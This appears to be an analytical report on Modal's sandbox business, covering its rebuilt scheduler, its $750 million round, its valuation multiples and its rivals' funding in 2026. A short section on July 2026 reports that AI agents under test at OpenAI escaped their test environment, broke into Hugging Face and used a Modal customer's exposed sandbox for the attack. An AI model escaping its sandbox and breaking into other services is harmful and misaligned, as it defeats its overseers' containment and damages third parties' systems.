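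There is some evidence that large cloud providers find good software hard to copy. In March 2026 Microsoft added Fireworks's system to its own AI platform, even though the combination didn't meet some of Microsoft's usual security and privacy standards. The investment firm Activant Capital, in *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), concluded that Microsoft wouldn't have accepted this for a speedup of only 10%. However, Microsoft kept the contracts and billing, and therefore the customer relationships.

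Activant doubts the technical lead will last. Free programs such as vLLM and SGLang already do much of the work of running a model efficiently. People in the industry told the firm that specially written software was only about 10% better on unmodified models, although the gap was wider on customers' fine-tuned ones. Activant thinks AI may soon write the GPU code that now requires rare specialists, which could leave independent companies with a lead of 18 to 24 months.

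### What sandboxes add

Modal's best argument for a higher margin rests on its sandboxes, which brought in about 30% of revenue in October. They run mostly on ordinary processors, which are easier to get than GPUs. If Modal's base price for a processor core just covered its costs, the sandbox price, which is three times as high, would give a gross margin of 67%.

The real margin could be lower, because Modal promises not to interrupt a sandbox to reclaim the machine and so may have to rent more expensive machines for sandboxes. It could also be higher, because Modal fits hundreds of mostly idle sandboxes on one machine and bills each for at least a minimum amount of processor time and memory.

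Suppose sandboxes have a gross margin of 60% and everything else has 20%. With 30% of revenue from sandboxes, Modal's overall margin is 32%. To reach 50%, Modal would need either three quarters of its revenue to come from sandboxes or a better margin on GPUs.

Sandboxes may also keep customers from leaving. Srivastava said that customers easily switch between suppliers of bare GPUs but stay when a supplier's software is part of their product, and that none of Baseten's 30 largest customers had ever left. Baseten sells such software, and a GPU shortage is a bad time to switch suppliers anyway.

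Activant makes a similar argument about Modal. A company that moves its agents to another service has to rebuild the environment they work in. A lab that moves a reinforcement learning run has to check that the model still learns properly, and a failed run can cost it tens of millions of dollars. But Activant points out that a customer can leave its sandboxes on Modal and send its language model requests to the cheapest provider. Modal would then lose the GPU revenue from those requests.

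## June to August 2026: a rebuilt sandbox system and a compromised customer account

Sandboxes can raise Modal's margin only if the company can supply as many as its largest customers want, and by mid-2026 it was falling short. Weld and Adams, in *Scaling to 1 million concurrent sandboxes in seconds*, give the limit as 50,000 running sandboxes per customer. Their post appeared on Hacker News on 16 July, according to Plushcap's *Modal on HN* (2026).

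That ceiling is half of the 100,000 sandboxes that Amplify Partners said one AI lab was already running. Modal may have made an exception for the lab, or one of the figures may be imprecise. But reinforcement learning customers needed to start hundreds of thousands of sandboxes in a burst whenever a model began a new set of attempts, and to have millions running at once.

Modal's everyday traffic was much lighter. It ran "millions" of sandboxes a day. If that means three million lasting ten minutes each, about 21,000 would have been running at once, on average.

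### Two database writes for every sandbox

In the old system, Modal put each request for a sandbox in a queue and recorded it in the Postgres database. Several schedulers handled the queue in parallel. Each picked a machine assuming that no other scheduler was about to fill it, and a central check caught cases where two had picked the same space. Modal then wrote to Postgres again to record which machine had the sandbox.

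At 300 new sandboxes a second, this comes to 600 database writes a second, which is not a heavy load. But starting a million sandboxes in a minute would take about 33,000 writes a second. Modal couldn't easily split the database, because the rest of the system relied on a single, always current record of every sandbox.

The database was one of several bottlenecks that Weld and Adams's team found and fixed one after another. Modal also ran a clean-up process for every sandbox that finished, so a burst of short sandboxes left a huge backlog. More sandboxes required more machines, which strained the software that adds, removes and checks machines.

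### What Kubernetes would have cost

Weld and Adams explained why ordinary container managers have the same trouble by describing Kubernetes, which Modal never used for its sandboxes. The basic unit in Kubernetes is a pod, which usually holds one container. When a customer asks for a pod, Kubernetes writes the request to a central store called etcd. The scheduler then picks a machine, which can start the pod only after the scheduler writes its choice to etcd.

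Three costs grow with size:

- **Choosing machines.** In the worst case, the scheduler compares every pod with every machine, and by default it handles pods one at a time. A million pods and 30,000 machines make 30 billion comparisons. At a microsecond each, they would take more than eight hours. A real scheduler can stop looking once it has found a machine that fits, so this is an upper limit.
- **Recording pods.** Each pod causes several writes to etcd during its life, and etcd is hard to split up, much like Modal's Postgres database.
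- **Checking on machines.** Every machine regularly reports that it is still working. Kubernetes' *Leases* explains that each report is an update request to the central system, and Kubernetes' *Node Status* gives the default interval as 10 seconds. With 30,000 machines, that is 3,000 updates a second before anyone has started a single pod.

Kubernetes' *Considerations for large clusters* lists official limits of 5,000 machines and 150,000 pods per cluster. A million sandboxes would need at least seven clusters and a way to divide requests among them. Weld and Adams acknowledged that engineers can exceed these limits, but generally only by rewriting or replacing etcd and building a more complicated scheduler.

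### Scheduling without a central record

Modal decided to rebuild its sandbox system from scratch. Four engineers rented a house in Miami Beach and spent eight days writing a prototype. The whole project took months because they then had to recreate every existing sandbox feature on the new system.

The new design drops the central record. Each machine that runs sandboxes, which Modal calls a worker, keeps the authoritative record of its own sandboxes and free space. A new sandbox starts like this:

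1. Workers regularly publish their current state to a shared stream in Redis, a fast data store that works in memory.
2. A group of scheduling servers reads the stream, and each keeps its own copy of the workers' states in memory.
3. A customer's request reaches one of these servers, which picks a worker using its copy.
4. The server contacts that worker directly. The worker starts the sandbox if it has room and refuses if it doesn't.
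5. Modal saves the details of the sandbox to permanent storage, mostly after the sandbox has begun to start.

The customer's request makes only two trips over the network, one to the scheduling server and one to the worker, and it doesn't wait for a database. If requests pile up, Modal can add scheduling servers, since they don't need to coordinate with one another. Modal also combines control messages about many sandboxes on the same worker, so most of its internal traffic no longer grows with each additional sandbox.

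The workers still share one component, the Redis stream they all publish to. Modal's load tests suggested that the stream would keep working well beyond 100,000 workers. Message order doesn't matter, so Modal could split the stream if necessary.

### The price of stale information

The scheduling servers' copies are always slightly out of date. If a worker reports room for 12 more sandboxes and several servers send it 15 in total before its next report, it has to refuse three. If every server always picked the emptiest worker, they would all send their sandboxes to the same one until it reported again.

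Picking workers partly at random avoids this. One of the system's engineers wrote on Hacker News that the servers choose probabilistically, based on how busy each worker is and what the sandbox needs.

In a simplified version, a server picks workers completely at random until one accepts. If a share f of the workers turns out to be full, each try succeeds with probability 1 − f, and the average number of tries is

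```
average tries = 1 / (1 − f)
```

The chance that a request needs more than three tries is f³.

| Share of workers that are full | Average tries | Chance of needing more than three |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 10 | 73% |

A few refusals do little harm, since each adds only another short trip over the network. Refusals become a problem when nearly all workers are full. Modal's real servers should do better than this table shows, because their copies let them avoid workers that were already full at the last report.

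Modal also spreads sandboxes evenly across workers to reduce refusals. For example, if 100 workers can hold 50 sandboxes each and Modal has 4,000 to place, packing them tightly would fill 80 workers and leave 20 empty. Spreading them evenly would put 40 on each worker and leave room for ten more, so a server with old information would rarely pick a full worker.

The drawback of even spreading is that Modal pays for all 100 workers, while tight packing would leave 20 empty that it could stop renting. The engineer expected refusals to become a problem when about 90% of the capacity was in use, and wrote that Modal doesn't normally get close to that except in massive load tests. So the design needs some spare capacity, which reduces the margin on sandboxes.

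Saving details afterwards also means that Modal's permanent storage may have no record of a sandbox if a worker fails just after accepting it. A commenter on Hacker News asked which part of the system would then restart the sandbox, and got no answer in the discussion. Training software can usually repeat a lost attempt, but the loss would matter more to someone in the middle of a coding session.

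In the old system, the command that creates a sandbox returned immediately, even if the sandbox was still waiting for a machine. The command now waits until a worker accepts the sandbox, and fails with an error if none does in time, according to Modal's *Python SDK Release Notes* (2026). If there is a shortage of machines, a customer's program therefore gets an error when it tries to create the sandbox, and has to handle it.

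### A million sandboxes in under a minute

To test the new system, Modal created a million sandboxes as fast as it could. This took less than a minute, an average of more than 16,000 a second. Amplify had reported hundreds per second for a single customer. Weld and Adams wrote that the main limit was the test program, which couldn't send requests any faster.

Half of the sandboxes could run a customer's code within half a second of the request. Choosing a worker took tens of milliseconds of that time, and start times didn't noticeably increase as the number of sandboxes grew.

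Some sandboxes took much longer. Weld and Adams blamed much of this on programs competing for the Linux kernel and the network on the same worker. For example, each new sandbox needs its own network settings, and the kernel has a lock that lets only one program change such settings at a time. In early versions, the schedulers sent sandboxes to workers so quickly that some waited tens of seconds for the lock. Modal changed its network setup to fix the worst delays, but the lock still caused some of the delays in the final test.

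Rare delays matter more to customers who need many sandboxes at once. Suppose 1% of sandboxes start slowly (a hypothetical figure). A user who starts one will rarely see a delay. A training run that starts 100 and waits for all of them has a 63% chance of at least one slow start, and a run that starts 1,000 is almost certain to have one.

### What a million sandboxes means

The "under a minute" figure covers the time until workers had accepted the sandboxes and begun starting them, so the last ones may have become usable a little later. Weld and Adams didn't report how big the sandboxes were, what they ran, how long Modal kept them all running or how many failed.

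These details matter because an idle sandbox needs few computing resources. InfoQ (2026) covered a conference talk about keeping a million virtual machines, nearly all of them asleep, on a single server. The sleeping machines' saved state took up about 12 terabytes, which fits on ordinary drives. Modal's sandboxes weren't necessarily asleep, but the number of sandboxes alone is a poor measure of how much work a system can do. A million coding agents running tests would strain the processors, network and file system far more than a million idle sandboxes.

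The number of machines is also unclear. Weld and Adams wrote that a million sandboxes requires "many tens of thousands of compute nodes". That would be about 33 sandboxes per machine with 30,000 machines, or 20 with 50,000, far fewer than the hundreds per machine that Amplify reported.

Both could be right, since machines and sandboxes vary in size, and Modal may have kept extra room on each worker for the test. But the difference has a large effect on profit. If a machine costs Modal $1 an hour, each sandbox costs half a cent an hour when the machine runs 200 of them and 3 cents when it runs 33. At the low usage Amazon measured in its own sandboxes, Modal would charge 2 to 4 cents an hour per sandbox. It would keep most of that with 200 sandboxes on a machine and roughly break even with 33.

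The main obstacle to running a million sandboxes for a real customer is now getting enough machines. Weld and Adams wrote that their scheduler has no serious limits apart from available capacity. Running that many sandboxes still requires renting tens of thousands of machines, and providing them to a customer for a week costs much more than running a test that may have lasted minutes.

Modal's ordinary customers can't start a million sandboxes. According to Modal, the default limit is 250 at once on the cheapest plan and 10,000 on the next one up, and large companies negotiate their own limits.

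### An outside test with 100,000

A month before Modal published its result, ComputeSDK, which benchmarks sandbox providers, ran a smaller test. Its *Scale Invitational 2026* (2026) lists six participants, including Modal and E2B, and a target of 100,000 sandboxes at once.

The organizers first had to work out how to measure this. Snelling's *What 100,000 concurrent sandboxes has taught us so far* explains that their early tests created sandboxes and then quickly deleted them. This showed how fast a provider could create sandboxes, but not whether it could keep 100,000 running at once. A single test machine also reached its own limits before the tests revealed much about the provider. The final version used 1,000 machines, sent all the requests at once and kept the sandboxes running until the total reached its peak.

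ComputeSDK's *Sandbox milestones* shows that Modal passed the test. ComputeSDK results for the same test show that E2B and another provider, Isorun, also passed. The table gives average times to create a sandbox and then run a first short command in it.

| Provider | Create the sandbox | Run the first command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isorun | 0.10 s | 0.03 s | 0.13 s |
| E2B | 0.74 s | 0.38 s | 1.12 s |
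| Modal | 0.34 s | 1.38 s | 1.72 s |

Modal was the slowest of these three, and its time was well above the half-second median from its own test. But this is weak evidence that its sandboxes are slower in general. ComputeSDK warns that other factors interfered with everything it measured except whether each provider could hold 100,000 sandboxes. It also sent all its requests at the same moment, whereas Modal's test spread a million requests over most of a minute. Its results don't identify which of Modal's two systems it tested.

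Amplify, which owns shares in Modal, offers another possible reason for such gaps. It says some competitors, which it didn't name, run in only one region, so they can keep container files and spare machines close to the scheduler. Modal has to spread both over many regions.

The test also makes Modal's lead look smaller than its engineers suggested. Weld and Adams wrote that no other existing system was designed for the scales their customers wanted. But Tensorlake, one of the six participants, advertises up to five million sandboxes per project in its undated *How we got to 5,000,000 sandboxes per project*. Like Modal's, this is a company's claim about its own product, but Modal evidently isn't the only company rebuilding its scheduler for customers of this size.

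Customers could already try the new system in beta when Weld and Adams's post appeared in July. From 12 August Modal let them switch without changing their code, and on 28 September, two weeks before the funding announcement, it made the new system the default. Sandboxes with GPUs, which some agents need for machine-learning experiments, still run on the old system, according to Modal's *V2 Sandboxes*.

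### A customer's account in July

In early July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In the process, they compromised a Modal customer and used the customer's sandbox as a base for the larger attack. Reuters' *OpenAI rogue agent compromised customer at second tech firm* (2026) reported this at the end of the month, citing a Modal executive and two other sources.

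Bubna said the agents hadn't compromised Modal's own platform. He told Axios that the customer had left an application open to anyone on the internet. Modal said in a separate statement that the agents had stayed inside the customer's container and that the incident hadn't affected any other customers.

This distinction matters because Modal runs strangers' code. If its isolation failed, a program in one customer's sandbox could take over the machine and reach other customers' files. Every customer would be at risk, however careful they had been, and only Modal could fix the problem.

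When one customer's application is exposed, an intruder can do whatever that application can do, which may include reading its data, using any keys stored there and running up the customer's bill. Other customers are still protected, and the affected customer can end the exposure by requiring a login.

Modal says its isolation held, and it has an obvious interest in that being true. But the claim is plausible, because the customer had built the application to run code from the public, so the agents could use it without breaking out of the sandbox. OpenAI said its agents had broken into four accounts at four services, and that it had found nothing else as serious as the attack on Hugging Face.

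Stronger isolation, such as a virtual machine for each sandbox, wouldn't have prevented this. A sandbox protects the machine it runs on and the other customers there, but protecting the rest of the internet from the code inside requires limits on network traffic.

Modal pointed out that it never exposes sandboxes to the public by default, so the customer must have chosen to do so. After the incident, Modal advised customers to require a login for anything open to the internet and to allow only the outgoing connections they need, which its default settings don't do.

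## October 2026: the $750 million round and the $1 billion run rate

Modal was already negotiating its next round when it made the new sandbox system the default. Bloomberg reported the talks on 23 September 2026. Axios broke the news of the completed deal on 14 October, with details that, according to Colliander, Bernhardsson had given it exclusively. Modal published an announcement the same day.

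Accel, which led the round, had become a shareholder only in May, in the more expensive part of the Series C. Kleiner Perkins, another large venture firm, joined as a new investor. Stanciuc reported that every existing investor joined the round too, from Amplify Partners, which had led the seed round, to General Catalyst and Redpoint, which had led the Series C.

| Term | Figure |
|---|---|
| Amount invested | $750 million |
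| Post-money valuation | $15.75 billion |
| Pre-money valuation | $15 billion |
| Share of the company for the round's investors | 4.8% |
| Valuation compared with May | 3.4 times |
| Price per share compared with May | 3.2 times |
| Total raised since 2022 | about $1.22 billion |

The pre-money figure is correct only if Modal itself sold all the shares. If founders or employees sold some of theirs in the round, the investors still own 4.8%, but Modal received less than $750 million.

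As in the Series C, the price per share rose less than the valuation because the valuation includes the new cash. If Modal issued no other shares after May, $1 million invested in the second part of the Series C is now worth $3.2 million on paper. If the tranche sizes assumed earlier are also correct, $1 million invested in the first part is worth about $5.7 million.

A valuation is more convincing when a new investor leads the round, because an existing shareholder that agrees to a high price also raises the value of the shares it already owns. Accel was already a shareholder, but it still had to pay that price for its new shares. Kleiner Perkins had no earlier stake.

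Modal will spend part of the money on new products. Deutscher reported that the company plans services for reinforcement learning and post-training, the stages that improve a model after it has learned from a large body of text. By late November Modal had released two of them. Spindle lets a customer set up a server for training open models with one command, and Modal Dojo is a library of ready-made parts for training language models.

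A company with just over 200 employees is unlikely to spend $750 million on software, but it could spend that much on GPUs. With upfront payments like those in the earlier three-year example, $750 million would secure about 24,000 to 36,000 GPUs.

### Usage, revenue and sandboxes

Bernhardsson said that usage had tripled since May, that the company had grown more than 15-fold in a year, and that there was "no sign of slowing down."

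The first two are consistent. Annualized revenue grew about 3.3-fold, from just over $300 million in May to just over $1 billion in October, or 27% a month. Growing 15-fold in a year requires growth of 25% a month. At either rate, revenue doubles about every three months.

Revenue seems to have grown slightly more than usage. Modal's GPU price increases since June could explain the difference, as could customers moving to more expensive chips. But all these figures are rounded, and "tripled" could easily mean 3.3 times.

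It is harder to tell whether growth was slowing. Sacra has estimated Modal's annualized revenue at several points. The growth rates below are calculated with each estimate dated to the middle of its month, except the one for the end of 2025.

| Date | Annualized revenue | Average growth per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $160 million | |
| May 2026 | $330 million | 17% |
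| July 2026 | $545 million | 29% |
| September 2026 | $825 million | 23% |
| October 2026 | $1 billion | 21% |

On these numbers, Modal's growth rate peaked in early summer and then fell, although the company added more dollars of revenue each month than before. However, the last two rows depend heavily on the dates. If the September estimate is for the end of the month, Modal grew by 21% in two weeks, which would be its fastest growth yet.

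Sandboxes had a run rate of over $100 million in May, more than a third of Modal's total. By October it was $300 million, so it had at most tripled. The run rate for everything else rose from under $200 million to about $700 million, growing at least 3.5-fold. The rest of the business apparently grew faster than sandboxes, which Stanciuc called one of Modal's fastest-growing products.

The price increases may also explain part of the apparent drop in sandboxes' share, because they didn't apply to the processors and memory that sandboxes use. Sales of models by the token, which Modal began that summer, may explain some of it too. But the drop is small, and if sandboxes brought in $340 million and Modal rounded down, their share may not have fallen at all.

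Customers had started close to 3 billion sandboxes by October, up from just over 1 billion by May. That is nearly 2 billion in five months, or about 13 million a day. If sandbox revenue grew steadily, Modal earned roughly $75 million from sandboxes over that period, or about 4 cents each. That is the price of about 25 minutes in a sandbox that averages half a core and 1 GiB of memory.

The other $700 million equals the revenue from about 19,000 H100s running around the clock at Modal's list price. The actual number of GPUs must be different, because customers use many kinds of chips, large customers get discounts, and some of the revenue comes from CPUs and memory.

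### A trillion tokens for $42,000

According to the announcement, Jev, a model from Modal's customer TypeSafe AI, processed a trillion tokens in its first three days, an average of 3.9 million a second. Bernhardsson called Jev "one of the fastest-growing products ever."

*Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) describes Jev as a model for making decisions inside other software. Jev is unusual because it doesn't write text. For example, a program might send it a customer's email and a list of departments, and Jev would pick a department and give the probability that its choice is right. It produces all its answers at once, not token by token, so a reply takes 70 to 500 milliseconds.

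TypeSafe, which Almeida founded, charges only $42 per billion input tokens and nothing for output, so a trillion input tokens cost about $42,000 at list price. The same number would cost $3 million with Kimi K3, at the full price for text the model hasn't already processed.

Spread over three days, $42,000 is $583 an hour, enough to rent about 136 H100s from Modal at list price. Unless TypeSafe was selling below cost, the launch kept fewer than 136 GPUs busy on average. Its bill may have been higher, because it needed spare capacity for busy periods, and Almeida acknowledged that TypeSafe can't prove its prices aren't subsidized. But $583 an hour is about $5 million a year, or half a percent of Modal's run rate.

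Jev's usage kept rising after the launch. *Jev 日处理量达 1 万亿 Token* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on a *Wall Street Journal* interview, quoted Almeida as saying in late September that Jev had reached a trillion tokens a day about a week earlier. At list price, that volume would bring in about $15 million a year. Even if Jev ran entirely on Modal and TypeSafe paid Modal all of that revenue, Jev would account for 1.5% of Modal's run rate.

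For the launch, Modal's announcement gives one trillion tokens in three days, but the title of its customer story on TypeSafe gives "trillions". The lower figure is more likely, since Almeida's remark suggests that Jev did not reach a trillion tokens a day until about a week after its mid-September release.

A trillion tokens is also unremarkable for a company that runs AI models. Fireworks (2026) reported in July that its daily volume had nearly tripled from 15 trillion tokens. Jev's launch is better evidence that Modal can handle a sudden surge in demand than that Modal makes much money from one.

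Bernhardsson also named more than a dozen other customers, some of which offer Modal through their own products. Anthropic's Claude Science, for instance, lets scientists run their calculations on Modal, and Cognition lets customers run its coding agent, Devin, in Modal's sandboxes. Such deals could bring Modal many users it would never have reached itself, but they also leave another company in charge of the relationship with those users.

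### What a run rate leaves out

Companies have no standard way to calculate a run rate. Most multiply a month's revenue by 12, but some use a quarter, a week or a day. For a company growing by 27% a month, a run rate based on the last week of a month would be about 10% higher than one based on the whole month.

Some of the revenue may not recur. An AI lab that trains a new model may need tens of thousands of sandboxes and many GPUs for a few weeks and then stop. If one such project brought in $10 million in the latest month, it would add $120 million to the run rate, even if the lab never returned. A subscription business's run rate is more reliable because its customers have usually signed up for a year.

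A run rate also leaves out costs. If Modal's gross margin were 25%, a $1 billion run rate would leave $250 million a year in gross profit to pay for staff, offices and everything else. The valuation would then be 63 times that amount.

### Estimating a year of actual revenue

Modal has not reported its revenue for the twelve months before the round, but Sacra's figures allow an estimate. Its run rate was about $70 million in mid-October 2025, judging by the $60 million that Reuters reported for September and by Bernhardsson's claim of 15-fold growth. The calculation below starts from that figure and assumes that the run rate grew linearly between successive Sacra estimates.

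| Period | Average run rate | Months | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-October to end of December 2025 | $115 million | 2.5 | $24 million |
| January to mid-May 2026 | $245 million | 4.5 | $92 million |
| Mid-May to mid-July | $438 million | 2 | $73 million |
| Mid-July to mid-September | $685 million | 2 | $114 million |
| Mid-September to mid-October | $913 million | 1 | $76 million |
| Total | | 12 | $379 million |

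By this estimate, Modal took in about $380 million in the year before the announcement, half of it in the last three months. The valuation is about 41 times the year's estimated total, and the $1 billion annual run rate that Stanciuc reported is more than two and a half times that total.

Sacra's estimate that Modal had $90 million in annualized revenue in June 2025 is probably wrong. Reuters, after interviewing Bernhardsson, reported $60 million for that September. Both figures can be right only if Modal lost a third of its revenue over the summer. The Information's figure of nearly $40 million for March 2025 also fits better with $60 million in September. If Modal had still been at $90 million in October 2025, its revenue would have grown about 11-fold over the following year, not 15-fold.

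The estimate doesn't use the June figure, but Sacra may have made similar mistakes elsewhere. Its numbers for May and October 2026 roughly match Modal's own, but nobody has confirmed its figures of $160 million, $545 million and $825 million for other dates. An error in the earliest would have little effect on the total, because Modal earned most of its revenue later in 2026. If annualized revenue was $110 million at the end of 2025, the total would fall only to about $365 million.

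A second estimate can do without Sacra. If a company's run rate grows at a constant percentage rate from R₀ to R₁ in a year, its revenue for that year is

```
revenue = (R₁ − R₀) / ln(R₁ / R₀)
```

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With R₀ at $67 million and R₁ at $1 billion, the formula gives revenue of $345 million, which puts the valuation at about 46 times revenue. The two methods give similar results, so Modal's actual revenue was probably between $300 million and $400 million.

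The same formula makes it possible to compare companies that grow at different speeds. Suppose four companies all have a valuation of 15.75 times their run rate:

| Growth of run rate in the past year | Past year's revenue as a share of run rate | Multiple of past year's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 91% | 17 |
| 2 times | 72% | 22 |
| 5 times | 50% | 32 |
| 15 times | 34% | 46 |

Modal's valuation multiple is nearly three times as high when based on past revenue as when based on the run rate. The choice would make little difference for a company growing by 20% a year.

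Modal's revenue for calendar 2026 will be higher than for the twelve months before the round. According to the first estimate, the company had taken in about $355 million by mid-October. If its run rate stayed at $1 billion, it would add another $208 million by the end of December, for a total of about $560 million.

### The same multiple at a higher price

Investors paid about the same multiple of the run rate in October as they had in May.

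| Round | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series B, September 2025 | $1.1 billion | $60 million | 18 |
| Series C, first part, early 2026 | $2.5 billion | about $160 million | about 16 |
| Series C, second part, May 2026 | $4.65 billion | $300 million | 15.5 |
| Series D, October 2026 | $15.75 billion | $1 billion | 15.75 |

The $160 million is Sacra's estimate for the end of 2025. The first part of the Series C came a little later, when revenue was probably higher, so its true multiple may have been lower than 16.

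Since the Series B, Modal's valuation has grown about 14-fold and its run rate nearly 17-fold. So the valuation rose because revenue did, and it is now a lower multiple of run rate than it was then.

Modal did, however, become more expensive relative to its past revenue. The same method as above gives revenue of about $140 million for the twelve months before the Series C, so the valuation was about 33 times past revenue. By October the multiple was about 41. The run rate had risen further above past revenue because growth had sped up.

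Investors would reply that they are paying for Modal's future revenue. If the run rate stays at $1 billion, Modal's revenue over the next year will be $1 billion, and the valuation is 15.75 times that. If the run rate doubles steadily over the year, revenue will be about $1.44 billion and the multiple about 11. If it halves steadily, revenue will be about $720 million and the multiple about 22.

Past growth doesn't settle which of these is most likely. Modal's monthly growth rate had risen twice since mid-2025, from about 7% to 22% and then to 27%, even as the company got bigger. But another year of 15-fold growth would take the run rate to $15 billion, and Modal would have to find enough computing power to support it when GPUs were already scarce. Growth has to slow a great deal at some point. The valuation makes sense if the run rate at least doubles or triples before then and Modal keeps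 a reasonable share of the revenue as profit.

### When new shares carry extra rights

The $15.75 billion valuation applies the newest price to every share, even though shares in most start-ups don't all carry the same rights. Founders and employees usually own common shares, while investors buy preferred shares with additional rights. The most common right is a liquidation preference, which lets investors get their money back before common shareholders receive anything if the company is sold or closed.

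Larkspur, the invented company from earlier, has 8 million old shares and 2 million new ones that investors bought for $10 each, so its post-money valuation is $100 million. Suppose it has a 50% chance of selling for $150 million and a 50% chance of selling for only $10 million. The new shares have a liquidation preference of $10 each.

| | Sale for $150 million | Sale for $10 million | Average |
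|---|---|---|---|
| Each new share | $15 | $5 | $10 |
| Each old share | $15 | $0 | $7.50 |
| Whole company | $150 million | $10 million | $80 million |

In the good case, the new investors do better by giving up their preference and taking the same $15 a share as everyone else. In the bad case, their preference entitles them to the whole $10 million. A new share is therefore worth the $10 they paid, but an old share is worth only $7.50. The company is worth $80 million on average, so the post-money valuation is 25% too high, even though nobody lied or made a mistake.

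In *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) measured this effect in 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They took the terms of each company's shares from legal filings and used a financial model to value each class of shares separately. The reported valuations were on average 48% above the model's estimates, and for 14 companies they were more than twice as high.

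Stronger rights than Larkspur's produced some of the largest gaps. In their working paper, Gornall and Strebulaev found that 14% of the 135 companies had guaranteed their newest investors a certain return if the company went public, 24% let investors block a stock market listing at too low a price, and 32% had to repay their newest investors before all others. Common shares, which have none of these protections, were overvalued by 58%, and 65 of the companies were worth less than $1 billion once the researchers allowed for the terms.

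These figures come from a model, and a different model would give different ones. They can be compared with a market price in the case of the payments company Square. According to Stanford GSB (2017), Square's headline valuation as a private company was $6 billion, while the model put it at $2.2 billion. Square went public in 2015 at $2.66 billion, much closer to the model's figure. This is only one example, and the researchers' own university chose it.

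A simple liquidation preference could have a large effect at Modal too, even though the new investors own less than 5%. If they are first in line, they get all their money back in any sale above $750 million. Suppose they expected Modal to be worth either $15.75 billion or $8 billion, with equal probability. They would get back $750 million in both cases, so they could pay the October price without expecting a loss, even though they thought Modal was worth only $11.9 billion on average. (They would want some profit as well, so this exaggerates the effect.)

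A company of Modal's size is more likely to go public than to be sold for $8 billion. Preferred shares usually convert to common shares at a listing and lose their preference, which is why guarantees and vetoes matter so much for large start-ups.

Press coverage of the Series D doesn't mention any such rights. Modal probably didn't have to offer unusual ones, since investor demand in May was so high that it sold more shares at nearly twice the price. Gornall and Strebulaev's average of 48% also comes from companies that raised money about a decade earlier, so subtracting it from Modal's valuation would be a guess. An outsider could check the rights of each class of shares in Modal's certificate of incorporation, which is public, as it is for other US start-ups.

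Employees have the most reason to do so. In October, a 0.01% stake in Modal was worth $1.575 million at the headline valuation. If Modal's common shares were overvalued by the study's average, an engineer's stake of that size would be worth about $1 million.

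## October to December 2026: rivals' rounds and the argument over prices

On 3 December 2026, seven weeks after Modal announced its Series D, its rival Baseten announced a round four times as large. It raised $3 billion in two tranches, at valuations of $26 billion and $30 billion, according to *Baseten Raises $3 Billion at $30 Billion Valuation* (Faisal, 2026). The investment firms Sands Capital and Altimeter Capital led the round, and Nvidia took part.

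Baseten had raised $300 million at a $5 billion valuation in January. In June it raised another $1.5 billion, again at two prices, which Verdict gives as valuations of $11 billion and $13 billion. Its top valuation rose sixfold between January and December. The two December prices are 15% apart, while the higher price in Modal's Series C was 86% above the lower one. If half of Baseten's December money came in at each price, the average valuation was about $28 billion, close to the headline figure.

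Baseten has raised more than $5 billion in total, compared with Modal's $1.22 billion. Baseten's chief executive, Tuhin Srivastava, said the company plans to buy its own data center capacity and is working toward a stock market listing.

### Growth without a dollar figure

Baseten reports its growth in multiples, and coverage of its two latest rounds gives no dollar figure for revenue. In June, Baseten's *Announcing our Series F* put revenue at 20 times its level a year earlier and inference volume at 40 times. Revenue per unit of inference had therefore halved, because either prices fell or customers moved to smaller models. In December, Baseten said its annual recurring revenue had tripled since June. Annual recurring revenue is similar to a run rate but should include only revenue the company expects to continue.

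Baseten's valuation rose 2.3-fold between June and December while its revenue tripled, so investors paid 23% less for each dollar of revenue in December than in June.

A rough dollar estimate can start from Baseten's annualized revenue of $30 million in March 2025. If the figure was at least that high in June 2025, growing 20-fold would bring it to at least $600 million in June 2026, and tripling that would give at least $1.8 billion in December. The $30 billion valuation would then be at most 17 times annualized revenue, close to Modal's multiple. The multiple may be lower, since Sacra estimates that Baseten had already reached $600 million by March 2026.

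According to TrustList's *Baseten raises $3bn Series G at $30bn to run companies' own models*, Baseten also claims net dollar retention of more than 400%, meaning that last year's customers now spend more than four times what they spent then. But many of its customers are new, and nobody knows yet how long they will stay. Sacra puts Baseten's annualized revenue at $200 million in December 2025. If customers from that time now spend four times as much, they account for $800 million of the current $1.8 billion. The other $1 billion would come from customers who have been with Baseten for less than a year.

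### Baseten starts selling sandboxes

In September Baseten bought Blaxel, a start-up that makes sandboxes for AI agents, for an undisclosed price (The Next Web's *Baseten buys Blaxel, a startup that builds sandboxes for AI agents*). Baseten is building Baseten Sandboxes on Blaxel's technology. Sacra lists the product as a private preview, so only selected customers can use it.

Blaxel gives every agent its own small virtual machine, while Modal mostly relies on gVisor. Baseten says a Blaxel sandbox can sit idle for months at almost no cost and resume in 25 milliseconds. That would be an advantage over Modal, whose snapshots of running programs are still experimental. Modal's median of half a second isn't comparable with the 25 milliseconds, because it is the time to create a new sandbox, not to resume an idle one.

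Baseten's main argument for the purchase is that an agent works faster when its model and its sandbox are in the same place. The gain depends on the task. If a round trip between data centers takes 50 milliseconds, an agent that runs 30 commands in ten minutes would save 1.5 seconds by avoiding those trips, or 0.25% of its time. An agent that has to answer a user within a second would benefit much more.

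Falling prices are probably the greater danger to Modal, because its best case for a higher margin depends on sandboxes. If competition forced it to cut sandbox prices by a quarter, the overall margin in the earlier example would fall from 32% to about 26%.

### Fireworks and Together

Fireworks, which Bloomberg calls Baseten's closest competitor, raised $1.51 billion at a $17.5 billion valuation in July (Reuters' *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks valued at $17.5 billion in latest funding* (2026)). Its run rate had just passed $1 billion, five times its level a year earlier, according to 东方财富网's *英伟达投资企业Fireworks估值达1750亿美元* (2026). That article's title mistakenly gives the valuation as $175 billion.

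By October Fireworks was discussing another round, at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion. The talks were at an early stage and the company declined to comment, according to 智东西's *黄仁勋投的复旦女学霸，又要融资了！估值冲刺2688亿* (2026), which cites Business Insider. Nexithon Technologies' *Fireworks AI Wants $40 Billion. Its Last Revenue Number Is From July* (2026) notes that $40 billion is 40 times the July revenue run rate and assumes growth that Fireworks hasn't disclosed.

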